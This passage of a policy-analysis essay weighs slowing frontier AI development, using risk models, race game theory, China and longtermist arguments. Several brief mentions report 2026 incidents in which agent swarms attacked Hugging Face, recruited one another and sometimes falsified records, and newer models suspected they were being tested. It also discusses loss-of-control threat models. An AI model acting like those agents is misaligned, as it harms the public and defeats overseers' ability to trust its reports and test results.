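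Slower development would also let companies choose safer methods over more efficient ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* mentions algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient, which a company in a race could hardly use without falling behind.

Slower progress would also give developers more time with systems that are strong enough to fail in ways they can learn from but too weak to do lasting harm. The attack on Hugging Face was this kind of failure. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, developers have at most a year to correct the fault before it could cause damage on that scale.

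Institutions may need the most time to prepare. A regulator that judges how dangerous each company is would need competent assessors with access inside the companies. The companies would need plans for emergencies, such as a training run that produces a more capable system than anyone expected. A pause may require less, since the AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order one with almost no preparation.

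### State risk and step risk

Slowing down also prolongs exposure to one kind of risk. In 2014 Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up with each month spent in a dangerous condition, from step risk, which comes with each advance to a stronger system. An AI system already in use creates state risk because every month gives it more chances to act against its developers' wishes. Training a stronger one creates step risk because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Gan compares this to mountaineering, where each day spent high up is dangerous and so is each stretch of climbing. A climber who goes at half speed spends twice as many days on the mountain and still has to climb every stretch.

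Suppose the path to superintelligence has ten steps, each step adds 2 points of risk, and each month adds 1 point. A laboratory that takes a step every month accumulates 20 points from the steps and 10 from the months, for a total of 30. If it takes a step every two months, the months add 20 points instead of 10, and the total rises to 40. But if the extra ten months of safety research halve all these risks, the total falls to 20, which makes the slower pace safer.

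Gan proves that if safety research achieves nothing, a laboratory that permanently gives a smaller share of its computing power to making AI more capable faces more total risk than one developing at full speed. In Gan's main example, a limit of this kind lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The case for slower development therefore depends on safety improving in the meantime.

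### When should people stop waiting?

Gan builds on a rule that Damon Binder proposed in 2021. Suppose people can launch a superintelligence whenever they like, and a successful launch would protect humanity from every other threat. Let p be the chance that launching now would destroy humanity, which safety work reduces each year. Let r be the yearly chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, destroys humanity first. Waiting another year improves the odds of survival as long as

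yearly fall in p > r × (1 − p)

The left side is the gain from a year of safety work. The right side is the chance that humanity is destroyed during that year in a case where a launch would have gone well.

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, and r is 0.1 percent, the two sides balance when p is about 1 percent. People who started with a launch risk of 25 percent would have to wait roughly 30 years. If safety work halved the risk every year, they should wait until it fell below 0.2 percent, but that would take only seven or eight years.

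The answer also depends on whose survival counts. A government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would be willing to launch at a risk of about 9 percent, far above what the rule recommends for humanity. The rule also leaves out people who die of ordinary causes during the wait, who are the main concern in Bostrom's 2026 timing model.

How long to wait therefore depends partly on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. Bostrom considered the risks of remaining in a world without advanced AI low compared with the risk of creating it, according to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of his 2014 book. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that halting technological development isn't safe once any risky technology exists. Development can produce protective technology sooner, and it makes people richer and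 so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

This is a good argument against stopping technology in general, but a weaker one against slowing the most advanced AI, because people could still develop vaccines and repair vulnerable software in the meantime. By late 2026, though, some of the state risk came from AI systems that already existed, so pausing AI development would not have removed it.

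### How much delay would safety require?

Gan combines both kinds of risk with safety research in a model of a takeoff. A laboratory divides its growing computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control, not extinction. Its hazard, roughly the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened yet, is

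hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

Speed is the capability gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to S halves the danger of every later system.

Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, including an 18-month takeoff at full speed with a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leading country stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up, so the regulator can allow 12 months of delay, extending the takeoff to 30 months.

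The regulator in the model also caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month, or a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe in a month. If the laboratory had no safety knowledge, merely having the final system would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the cap. At that rate, a catastrophe would take about eleven days on average. Safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to meet the cap. With all computing power going to safety research, each halving takes slightly more than 2.9 months, so the laboratory needs at least 17.2 months.

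That fits within the 30 months, but it leaves out the work of building the final system. Gan therefore considers a policy that includes that work too. For the first year, the laboratory stops improving its AI and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the full-speed path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, this takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest still goes to safety research.

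| | Full speed | One slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 30 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 8% |
| Five-year value of AI services lost | none | 13% |

The 8 percent figure assumes that safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as in the 75 percent case. If it were equally productive, the slow policy would leave a 2 percent risk. That policy would give customers nothing until the takeoff ended, which would be hard for any company to survive. A milder version, with 7.5 months of safety research at the start, loses only 4.1 percent of the five-year value and leaves an 8 percent risk if research is as productive as in the full-speed case.

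The AI Futures Project offered its numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It guessed that a good system of risk limits could reduce the danger from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause in the model would produce the same reduction. The model assumes that delay makes AI safer, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

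It is more useful for showing what the assumption implies. If research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could both keep the hazard below the ceiling and keep the delay within a year. Gan also assumes that giving safety research twenty times its usual share of computing power makes it only 2.74 times as fast. If that is roughly right, spending more would help, but a company would still need time.

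### When is extra time worth most?

In Gan's main scenario, a month-long pause helps more the earlier it happens. At the start of the takeoff, a pause during which safety research continues at its usual rate prevents about fifty times as much hazard as it creates, because the existing system isn't very dangerous yet and nearly all the danger still lies ahead. By month 15.9 of the full-speed path, such a pause adds more hazard than it prevents.

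The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. Gan finds that this can be right if stronger systems make safety research more productive and early knowledge becomes outdated. When research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of early knowledge becomes outdated, the best time to start a one-year pause is about nine months in. But waiting until then only reduces the final risk from 30 percent to 27 percent, so pausing too early would add much less risk than pausing too late.

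It matters more whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety, reduces the risk from 75 percent to 15 percent. If half of what researchers learn fades as AI advances, the same pause reduces the risk only to about 31 percent.

For a similar reason, Amodei favours slowing down now but thinks it made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause and effective altruists debated the idea on the EA Forum. He says the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. Models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying alignment in them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks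 an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment.

The 2026 incidents support Amodei's claim about present models, because nobody could have learned in 2023 how hundreds of agents recruit one another for an attack. But his argument is about technical research. Governments didn't need capable models to start training inspectors or writing laws, and an earlier slowdown might have helped them do so even if researchers had learned little about alignment. Amodei's bacteria comparison could also apply again, because today's models may be a poor guide to superintelligence.

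### Would computing power pile up?

During a pause, companies could keep buying chips and preparing data, and their researchers could keep finding ways to run AI more efficiently. When the pause ended, the companies might use all of this at once and make a much larger jump than steady progress would have produced. The AI Futures Project, which favours slowing down, compares unused computing power to "dry tinder" that could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed.

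In Gan's model, this jump is harmless. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory resumes with more computing power and spends less time at the dangerous later stages. But this result depends on the assumption that a step is equally dangerous however fast the laboratory takes it. People who worry about stored computing power believe that a sudden jump is more dangerous because nobody has time to notice and correct failures. Gan acknowledges that faster catching up could add risk if they are right.

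Laboratories don't have to use the computing power stored up during a pause for a sudden jump in capability. Under Gan's slow policy, the laboratory resumes at its old speed and puts the surplus into safety research. But someone has to enforce that limit after the pause as well as during it, and this gets harder as chips accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which two countries agree to pause when one is six months behind the other. If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it cheated two years later, it would need only 5.74 months because computing power had grown, even though the gap in capability hadn't changed.

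The objection is therefore strongest against a long pause that doesn't limit chip production, and much weaker against slowing AI gradually or a pause that also limits chips.

### Do technologies become safe through use?

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues that delay would interrupt the process that makes technology safe. Aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because many people used them and engineers corrected the problems that appeared. He thinks AI is following the same pattern, since language models have become better at doing what users want and staying within safety guidelines. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but he doesn't believe delay would meaningfully lower it.

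Barnett is right that laboratory work can't reveal everything, and his argument is a good reason to let the public use existing models. Slower development would still allow that. The simplest pause the AI Futures Project suggests would make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, so people would get more experience with each generation of AI before the next one arrived. One commenter on Barnett's essay added that society finds it harder to adapt when change is very quick. If AI becomes safe through use, that is a reason to keep each generation in use for longer.

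Aviation engineers could investigate crashes and learn from them because each crash killed only a tiny fraction of humanity. MIRI's point about the first critical try applies here too. Learning from AI systems in use would protect people from a permanent loss of control only if smaller failures gave enough warning.

Barnett wrote in January 2026 that he saw no empirical basis for thinking models' good behaviour was an elaborate deception. The incidents that summer didn't refute this, although some agents falsified records. But the most informative failures appeared during tests by developers and a government institute, not in public use. This suggests that testing before release can reveal more than Barnett allows.

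### What if safety research doesn't work?

Alignment might also be too hard for extra time to help much. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Newer Claude models had better test results, but they were also more likely to suspect they were being tested, so those results don't settle whether extra time helps.

Companies might also use the extra time to make AI more capable rather than safer. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two kinds of work, so a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. It suggests making companies publish the results of their required safety research. A company that used the computing power meant for that research to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

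People who favour slowing down disagree about how much time they need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause but argues for slower progress, because he thinks the danger depends heavily on developers' choices and that the right ones could make it "very small". Lifland replies that making the danger that small would take many years of slower development, not one or two. He doesn't think researchers are close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

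In Gan's model, the required delay grows quickly if Lifland is right about the difficulty. At the assumed research productivity, slowing development just enough to stay below the hazard ceiling delays AI by 12 months. The delay rises to 25 months if research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

The weakness of safety research is therefore a strong objection to a short slowdown followed by business as usual. It is a good argument for full speed only if the research is nearly useless and people are certain to build superintelligence anyway. Even then, in Gan's example, hurrying lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about five percentage points, to 75 percent. If the research is that weak, the better conclusion is that nobody should build superintelligence until someone finds an approach that works.

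## Why would developers hurry if they share the fear?

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). Their companies kept building more capable AI. Perhaps these leaders don't believe their own warnings. Economists and philosophers have worked out another explanation, that a developer could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone.

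### Two teams trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

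Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and nobody knows how capable either team is. If both took full precautions, each would win half the time and there would be no disasters. Now suppose both choose a safety level of 0.8, and one team considers dropping to 0.79. Its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 to its expected payoff. Its AI would also be slightly more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The team gains overall by cutting safety, and the other team has the same reason to do so. This remains true until both reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. By then the winner causes a disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25, from 0.5 under full precautions.

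With n teams, each team chooses a safety level of µ/(en) or 1, whichever is lower, where e is the enmity between teams. If µ and e are equal, five teams would choose 0.2, which gives an 80 percent chance of disaster. They choose so little safety because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about how safe its AI would be if it won. With two teams, halving the enmity would raise the safety level from 0.5 to 1 and remove the danger.

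Knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. In a model of two competing teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if both know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.4. The other team could then win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.1, and it would prefer a small chance of success to none. To prevent this, the leader must choose a safety level no higher than its lead, and the average lead between two random teams is a third.

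Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams can lower the danger rather than raise it if each team knows only its own capability and if capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

### A race that isn't worth winning

Firms may race to build AGI even when they expect success to leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

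In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win. This reasoning works best in a crowded market, where one firm's departure would hardly reduce the danger. Bueno de Mesquita adds that it could explain why companies ask for regulation while investing billions in AI, since common limits would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics suspect that established companies want rules that protect their profits, though the same company could have both motives.

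*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition might matter, using the same 18-month takeoff and 75 percent risk as the model of delay. In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but the laboratory considers only its own share of the danger it creates.

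| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five competing laboratories | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three competing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Two competing laboratories | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule that binds every laboratory | 69 months | 6% |

These figures show how far competition can move each laboratory's behaviour from what all of them would prefer. They can't show that competition causes a 75 percent risk, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would race at that speed. The common rule in the table maximises the laboratories' joint payoff without counting anybody else's losses.

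The model also suggests that safety requirements alone would leave the risk high. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 percent, reduces the risk only to 54 percent, partly because the laboratories respond by racing harder. If only one laboratory slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

### Would a smaller disaster stop the race?

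Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a limited AI disaster probably wouldn't frighten developers into slowing down, though people sometimes hope it would.

In Tan's model, two sides are close to deploying AGI. Suppose a successful AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each side 500, and the AGI has a 60 percent chance of being aligned. The side that deploys can expect

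0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 500 − 10 = −150

and the side that waits can expect −0.4 × 500 = −200. Deploying is better by 50, even though both sides would be better off if nobody deployed. If a smaller disaster then convinces them that a catastrophe would cost 1,000, the two results become −350 and −400. Deploying is still better by 50, because the cost of catastrophe falls equally on both sides and cancels out.

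A scare can speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a side believes its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 50 percent. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe from 500 to 1,000 then raises the advantage of deploying first from 100 to 150. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and thinks it helps explain why people who worry about AI have founded companies to build it.

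This result depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will deploy just as soon and just as dangerously, so nobody in the model can make AGI arrive later and more safely. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race begins. There, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first.

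Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If the two sides shared the prize equally, the side that deployed first would gain nothing by it and still lose 10. Tan accepts that a disaster could stop the race if it led governments to require such sharing, or to make developers deposit money they would lose if they deployed uncertified AI. The model therefore gives good reason to doubt that fear alone would be enough to stop the race, but much less reason to think that warnings are useless, since frightened developers and governments can change the rules.

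### When can rivals hold back?

Real developers can respond to one another, and this makes restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and there is danger only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the danger is a constant hazard λ, both firms can keep to a safe pace without outside enforcement when

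λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

and racing by both stops being stable when λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 16 percent, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the hazard is below 2 percent a year, the firms race. Between 2 and 10 percent, they might race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 10 percent, the leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. This assumes the firms care only about future profits. Owners who also cared about their families' lives would hold back more readily.

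Restraint gets harder when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats in secret can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend openness about internal systems. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't punish a rival for cutting corners later. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to how AI companies behave, since the companies release new systems every few months and watch each other closely.

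The leader's choice also depends on how far safety lags behind capabilities. If capabilities are already far ahead, waiting for safety to catch up sacrifices so much growth, and leaves firms exposed to danger for so long, that the leader prefers to keep racing. Putting off a slowdown may therefore make it harder for developers to agree on one later.

### What about China?

The most common argument against slowing down is that a careful country would lose the lead to a less careful one. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, which authoritarian governments could use for world conquest and total control at home. He thought a tight race would be the most dangerous situation, since each side would abandon caution for fear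 of the other. He wanted democracies to have a lead large enough to give them a margin for safety. He called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

American politicians have come to describe AI development as a race. Rendall and colleagues quote a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

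In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify four assumptions behind the case for racing to build AGI first: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it would allow a country to dominate the others, national security depends on who gets it first, and some other country is racing or likely to race. They argue that even if all four hold, racing makes the winner more likely to lose control of its AI or start a war, and an AI that nobody controls gives no country an advantage. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Rendall and colleagues mention the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

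People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that this depends on how likely catastrophe is. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a country, losing −100, and a catastrophe −900. If both countries build superintelligence, each is equally likely to finish first.

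| Who builds | Our country's expected result if the danger is 5% | If the danger is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only our country | 50 | −150 |
| Only the rival | −140 | −300 |
| Both | −45 | −225 |

At 5 percent, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Building is better if the rival holds back, and it is also better if the rival builds. At 25 percent, building is better only if the rival builds. Neither country would want to break an agreement that it trusted the other to keep. The change comes when the danger exceeds

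W / (W + D)

where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe. With these numbers, that is 10 percent. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, so even someone who dreads Chinese domination can prefer that neither country builds.

Both governments have to believe in the danger, though. If the rival puts the danger at only 5 percent, it will build regardless, and our country then does better by building too, even if our own estimate is 25 percent. This may be the best explanation of why developers hurry despite sharing the fear, since one important competitor who doesn't share it, or whom the others don't trust, is enough to make the others hurry.

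The table leaves out the main lesson of *Racing to the Precipice*, that competition itself raises the danger. Suppose a rival building alone would take enough care to keep the danger at 25 percent, while a close race would raise it to 40 percent. Holding back would still give −300, but racing would now give −360, so the careful country should let the rival go first. With these numbers, racing becomes the worse choice once it raises the danger above 33 percent. Someone who considers permanent rule by the rival as bad as extinction would still race.

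The case for a country to race requires that a hostile rival is likely to build superintelligence even if the country holds back, that the country can control what it builds, and that losing would be bad enough to justify the extra danger. Aschenbrenner's version also requires the leader to spend its lead on safety, which is hard to do if it treats every lost month as a threat to national survival. The case for mutual restraint requires that both governments see a substantial danger and that each can check that the other is holding back.

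The case for racing depends heavily on China's intentions, and the evidence on them doesn't support it. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush to build it first could prompt China to start racing. China could also change course on its own, and an American government can't safely assume that it won't. That is a reason to find out what China is doing and to seek limits that both countries can verify before treating a race as inevitable.

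## Why do both communities put safety before speed, and is their agreement independent?

Companies hurry because they have rivals. Most existential risk researchers and effective altruists have no product to release, but they have had another reason to want speed. If advanced technology could do enormous good, every year of delay postpones that good. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers this argument and concludes that safety should take priority over speed by a huge margin.

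### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's argument at first seems to favor speed. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about ten trillion stars, and supposed that each could eventually support ten billion people. If so, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If future people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. By this reasoning, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity could.

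But a delay loses only part of the future, and extinction loses all of it. Suppose a civilisation spread across those stars would last a billion years and be equally good throughout, and let p be the chance that it ever comes about. Waiting D years to raise that chance by one percentage point is worthwhile if

(p + 0.01) × (1,000,000,000 − D) > p × 1,000,000,000

If p is 99 percent, people should be willing to wait up to 10 million years, and if p is 50 percent, almost 20 million. Bostrom gives the figure as "over 10 million years", since galaxies last for billions of years. No realistic delay is close to that long, so he told utilitarians, who want to maximize total wellbeing, to concentrate on reducing existential risk.

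The calculation assumes that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, and that a life counts as much in a million years as it does today. Bostrom thought his conclusion could still hold if these assumptions were relaxed somewhat, including by some discounting of the future. But even a small discount greatly reduces the figure of ten million years. If each year counts for 1 percent less than the year before, an extra percentage point of safety is worth only one or two years of waiting at the same values of p. Many philosophers, however, see no reason to value people less because they are born later.

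Bostrom's figure is also only an estimate of how much delay would be worth accepting for a one-percentage-point gain in safety. It doesn't show whether slowing AI would produce that gain.

### The same paper on people alive today

Bostrom then considered a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction would be terrible only because it would cut lives short. In 2003 he put the loss at about 40 years for each of six billion people. He considered that comparable to the toll of poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

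Bostrom added a complication that favours speed. Some people alive today might live to enjoy the benefits of a very advanced civilisation, which could include enormously long lives, perhaps because somebody finds a way to stop ageing. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 percent. People who die before the technology arrives get none of these benefits. Someone with a person-affecting view therefore has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and should care more about speed than a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live.

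Bostrom's 2026 paper comparing superintelligence to risky surgery develops this second half of the argument. The paper is less of a reversal than it seems, because he described the possibility in 2003.

### Hurrying some technologies and not others

Bostrom had already proposed a way to avoid choosing between speed and safety for technology as a whole. His 2002 paper on existential risks introduced differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies while hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He later applied the idea to AI in *Superintelligence*. Ord took it up in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because even when nobody can prevent a dangerous technology, people can try to have the protection ready first.

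Christiano gave a further reason to care about the order in which dangerous and protective technologies arrive. Growth must eventually run into physical limits, so a civilisation that grows faster now mostly reaches them a little sooner. Faster growth matters a great deal over the next few decades, but the order in which these technologies arrive could determine whether civilisation reaches those limits at all.

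Yudkowsky's change of mind shows that the case for putting safety before speed depends heavily on whether superintelligence would be safe by default. He co-founded MIRI to hasten smarter-than-human AI, and he has written that he expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to work out what was right and do it. If that were true, superintelligence would be the best protective technology, and it would make sense to build it as soon as possible. Once he stopped believing it, he saw the same enormous stakes as a reason to solve alignment first.

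AI is a difficult case for differential development because its benefits and dangers may come from the same abilities. A commenter on Barnett's essay against slowing AI suggested speeding up tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, while slowing large language models. Barnett answered that medical progress needs factories, supply chains and whole industries as well as discoveries. He said that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI scanners widespread, because the scanners depend on large plants for liquefying helium. General-purpose AI agents could help with all that work, and he thinks their usefulness is what makes them risky.

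He is probably right that narrow tools can't provide most of what people hope to get from AGI. But there is still a lot of room to change the order in which technologies are developed. Alignment research and the repair of vulnerable software are also protective technologies, and both can proceed without a more capable model.

### How effective altruists reached the same priority

Effective altruists came to AI by comparing it with other problems. They usually judge a problem by its scale (how much good solving it would do), its neglectedness (how few people and resources it already has), and its tractability (how much difference extra work would make). AI risk scored very well on the first two, since it could affect everyone and only a few thousand people work on it. Tractability was always the weak point, because nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the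 danger.

Longtermists base the scale of the stakes on Bostrom's argument about the future. A separate case can be made by counting only the roughly eight billion people alive now. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation. If that took the whole careers of 4,000 extra people, each would save 20,000 lives on average. If the effect were a hundred times smaller, each would still save 200.

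The assumption about 4,000 people is invented, and the real effect could be zero, or harmful if safety researchers mainly helped companies build AI faster. The example only shows that someone can rank AI risk very highly without giving any weight to people who don't exist yet.

The longtermist case and the present-lives case support the same research but different amounts of delay. On Bostrom's utilitarian calculation, lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies waiting ten million years. Barnett would not accept even a ten-year delay for the same reduction, because he counts mainly people alive today, who would lose medical advances while they waited. To support a slowdown, effective altruists who share his focus need to believe it would greatly reduce the danger. Some do, because they think the danger is large to begin with, which is a judgment about AI rather than ethics.

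Comparing problems in this way can also direct people away from alignment. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that people who move into less established areas would generally do more good than additional technical safety researchers. As more people work on a problem, each newcomer may add less.

### Would AI successors make up for human extinction?

Barnett accepts Bostrom's reasoning for a giant asteroid, which could leave nobody to settle the stars, but rejects it for AI. Systems capable of killing everyone would presumably survive afterwards, and they might build a civilisation and spread through space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for eight billion people, but the rest of the future would not be empty, so the astronomical numbers would no longer be enough to decide whether safety should come before speed.

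Bostrom's definition gives this objection some support. Its first half concerns the end of intelligent life that originated on Earth, and AI would be an example of such life. But the definition also covers a drastic and permanent loss of potential, so an AI civilisation would avoid the catastrophe only if it was valuable.

If the successors weren't conscious, nobody would be there to enjoy whatever they built, which Bostrom has compared to "a Disneyland without children". Barnett replies that this objection assumes without justification that only biological brains can produce consciousness. That is a fair complaint against anyone who is sure that AI could never be conscious, but it doesn't show that the systems that took over would be conscious.

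Conscious successors could also have bad lives or pointless aims. One commenter thought they might have only brief bursts of experience and never form a civilisation, and another worried about a future full of suffering. Greenblatt conceded that none of the considerations he listed made a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would have less moral value. But he argued that little of the value would come from what such systems consumed incidentally. If he is right, the value of their civilisation would depend mostly on what they were trying to bring about.

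The researcher David Denkenberger argued more generally that an AI future and a human one are very unlikely to be worth exactly the same, and that over billions of years even a small difference would be enormous. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone the end of human control, so the gain could be a short extra period rather than the whole future. Denkenberger replied that a small chance of keeping control permanently would be enough. If 10²³ lives were at stake, a one-in-a-billion chance would amount to 10¹⁴ lives in expectation, more than ten thousand times the present population.

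The arithmetic is correct, but Barnett distrusts this sort of reasoning. He points out that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, and doesn't believe anyone can predict the effects of an AI policy over billions of years. The long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of most events, because if nobody is alive in 2100, nobody will be alive in 3100 either. Another commenter noted that an observer five million years ago could have guessed that the arrival of humans would be bad for chimpanzees without foreseeing the details. But guessing that humans would be gone is much easier than guessing whether their successors' civilisation would be better or worse.

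AI could also cause human extinction without leaving any successors. A terrorist might use AI to design a disease that killed everyone before AI systems could maintain their own power stations. The machines would then fail soon afterwards, and Barnett's comparison with an asteroid would no longer support his argument.

Barnett has shown that the longtermist case for caution needs the often-omitted premise that the AI systems likely to replace humans would create much less value than humans would. His argument doesn't give longtermists a reason to hurry. Even someone who would welcome a universe of flourishing AI needs the AI to have aims that lead to flourishing, and developers can't reliably instil those aims if they can't reliably instil the goals they intend, so that person should want alignment solved first as much as anyone who wants humans to survive.

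### Can a dangerous world have a vast future?

Thorstad objects to the astronomical numbers for a different reason. Many people who worry about existential risk think the world is very dangerous. If it stays that dangerous, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives AI, so there is much less future to save.

A simple model illustrates his point. Suppose every century humanity survives is equally valuable, and each century after this one carries the same chance of extinction, r. If humanity gets through the present century, it can expect to last 1/r centuries, counting this one. Raising the chance of getting through by one percentage point is therefore worth a hundredth of that, or 1/r years.

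| Chance of extinction in each later century | Value of one percentage point of safety now |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years of civilisation |
| 1% | 100 years |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million years |

If the risk is 20 percent in every century including this one, removing all of this century's risk would be worth one extra century, which is a great achievement but not an astronomical one. Bostrom's figure of ten million years holds only if the chance of extinction eventually falls to about one in ten million per century.

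Longtermists usually reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that later centuries could be much safer. This is more plausible for AI than for most threats. Much of the danger from AI is step risk, which doesn't recur once the move to a stronger system has gone well. An aligned superintelligence might also protect people against wars and engineered diseases, and humans who had settled other planets would be harder to wipe out. Still, a drop from 20 percent to one in ten million is very large, and someone who thinks AI is dangerous would also need to show that everything after it will be almost perfectly safe.

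Thorstad's objection therefore substantially weakens the claim that reducing existential risk outweighs every other good. It doesn't affect the case based on the eight billion people alive today, because that case doesn't depend on how long civilisation lasts.

### One judgment or two?

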